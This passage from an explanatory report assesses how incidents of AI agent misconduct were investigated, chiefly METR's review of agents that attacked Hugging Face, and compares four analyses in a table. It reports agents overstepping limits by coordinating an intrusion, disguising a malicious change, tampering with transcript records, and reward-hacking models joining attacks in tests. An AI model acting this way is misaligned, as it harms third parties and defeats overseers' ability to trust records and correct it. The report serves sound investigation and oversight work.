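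The investigators had less success looking for a cause in training. They found no single root cause, but they found that Anthropic had removed some exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, partly because the exercises seemed to make it lazy. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake that probably contributed.

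### An outside investigation with limits

Independent investigation seems the obvious remedy for a developer's bias. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that outside researchers lead or closely review investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers should be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, and should find out whether model instances colluded.

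METR's investigation at OpenAI was more restricted. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redaction.

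The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. They revised their report substantially as a result. For example, they had taken "PHASEONE" to be the phase of a project, but it turned out to be the name of an agent. Transcripts picked for signs of the intrusion would also have been a poor guide to what most agents on the board were doing.

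Even the final records were incomplete and partly false. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had tampered with the record so that a command appeared to produce a result it had not produced. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but more skilful tampering would be harder to find. Investigators therefore could not assume, as they can in an ordinary trace analysis, that the agents had not edited the evidence.

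The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the agent's behavior was. METR's researchers disagreed with both analyses.

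OpenAI's own report provides only a weak check on METR's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI's report dates the start of the main part of the attack to July 8 and its peak to July 11–13. These dates fit METR's timeline, in which the message board started on July 8 and the attack on Hugging Face on July 11. However, OpenAI drew partly on METR's work, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it.

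### Six criteria applied to four analyses

These cases suggest six things to ask of any incident analysis:

- How complete was the evidence?
- Did the analyst consider rival explanations?
- Did anyone test the causal claims by changing the suspected cause?
- Was the analyst independent of the people who built or sold the system?
- Did a second analysis of the same evidence agree?
- Does the analysis yield a forecast that someone can later check?

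The table applies them to the experiment with six agents on chat and email in *Agents of Chaos*, Carlini's report on the 16 agents that built a compiler, METR's investigation and Anthropic's September assessment. The ratings are rough judgements, and a low rating does not mean the explanation is wrong.

| Criterion | *Agents of Chaos* | C compiler report | METR on Hugging Face | Anthropic, September 2026 |
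|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated agents involved? | In some cases | Yes, through shared code | Yes, about 1,200 | No, one agent per run |
| Evidence | Good: chat logs are public | Partial: public code history | Partial: over 90% of activity, some of it altered | Good for three incidents, limited for the fourth |
| Rival explanations | Partial: found that a user had kept one apparent loop going | Weak: one main explanation | Partial: left out causes in training | Good: compared several |
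| Causal tests | Weak: tried no fix for the main coordination failures | Good: divided the task and left the team as it was | Weak: main model unavailable | Good, but with simulated results |
| Independence | Partial: the researchers also provoked the failures | Weak: the developer's own account | Partial: outsiders, on OpenAI's terms | Weak: the developer's own account |
| Reanalysis | None known | None of the coordination failure | Partial: OpenAI's dates fit | Partial: overturned its own first account; METR agreed to investigate |
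| Checkable forecast | Weak: aimed only to show what can happen | Partial: teams will stall on tasks they cannot divide | Weak: wider pattern out of scope | Partial: failure rates for newer models in simulations |

The two developers' accounts have the best causal tests, and METR's outside investigation has some of the weakest. Developers can change their own systems and rerun them, while outsiders often get only the records. An outside investigator with the access METR asked for could also change and rerun the systems. Such access matters most for coordinated agents, because rerunning one agent does not recreate the messages the others would have sent.

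Anthropic's attempt to recreate part of the attack on Hugging Face has this problem. Its researchers placed each model in a simulated test that it could not complete honestly, with a message board where other agents had supposedly left notes on how to attack. None of the eight production models attacked, but a model trained to exploit flaws in its grading did so in 38% of runs. This is some evidence that such training makes an agent more likely to join an attack. The experiment does not test how hundreds of agents came to organise one, because the notes were already there when the model arrived.

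None of the four analyses does well on forecasting. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this severe, because none had combined mixed signs of a simulation with a task that had no permitted solution. It has since built such a test, in which Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models should therefore misbehave less often in similar situations, a prediction that later incidents could confirm or contradict. But the test is designed to provoke misconduct, and Anthropic does not know how often such situations arise in real use, so the percentages cannot be used to forecast how often misconduct will occur there.
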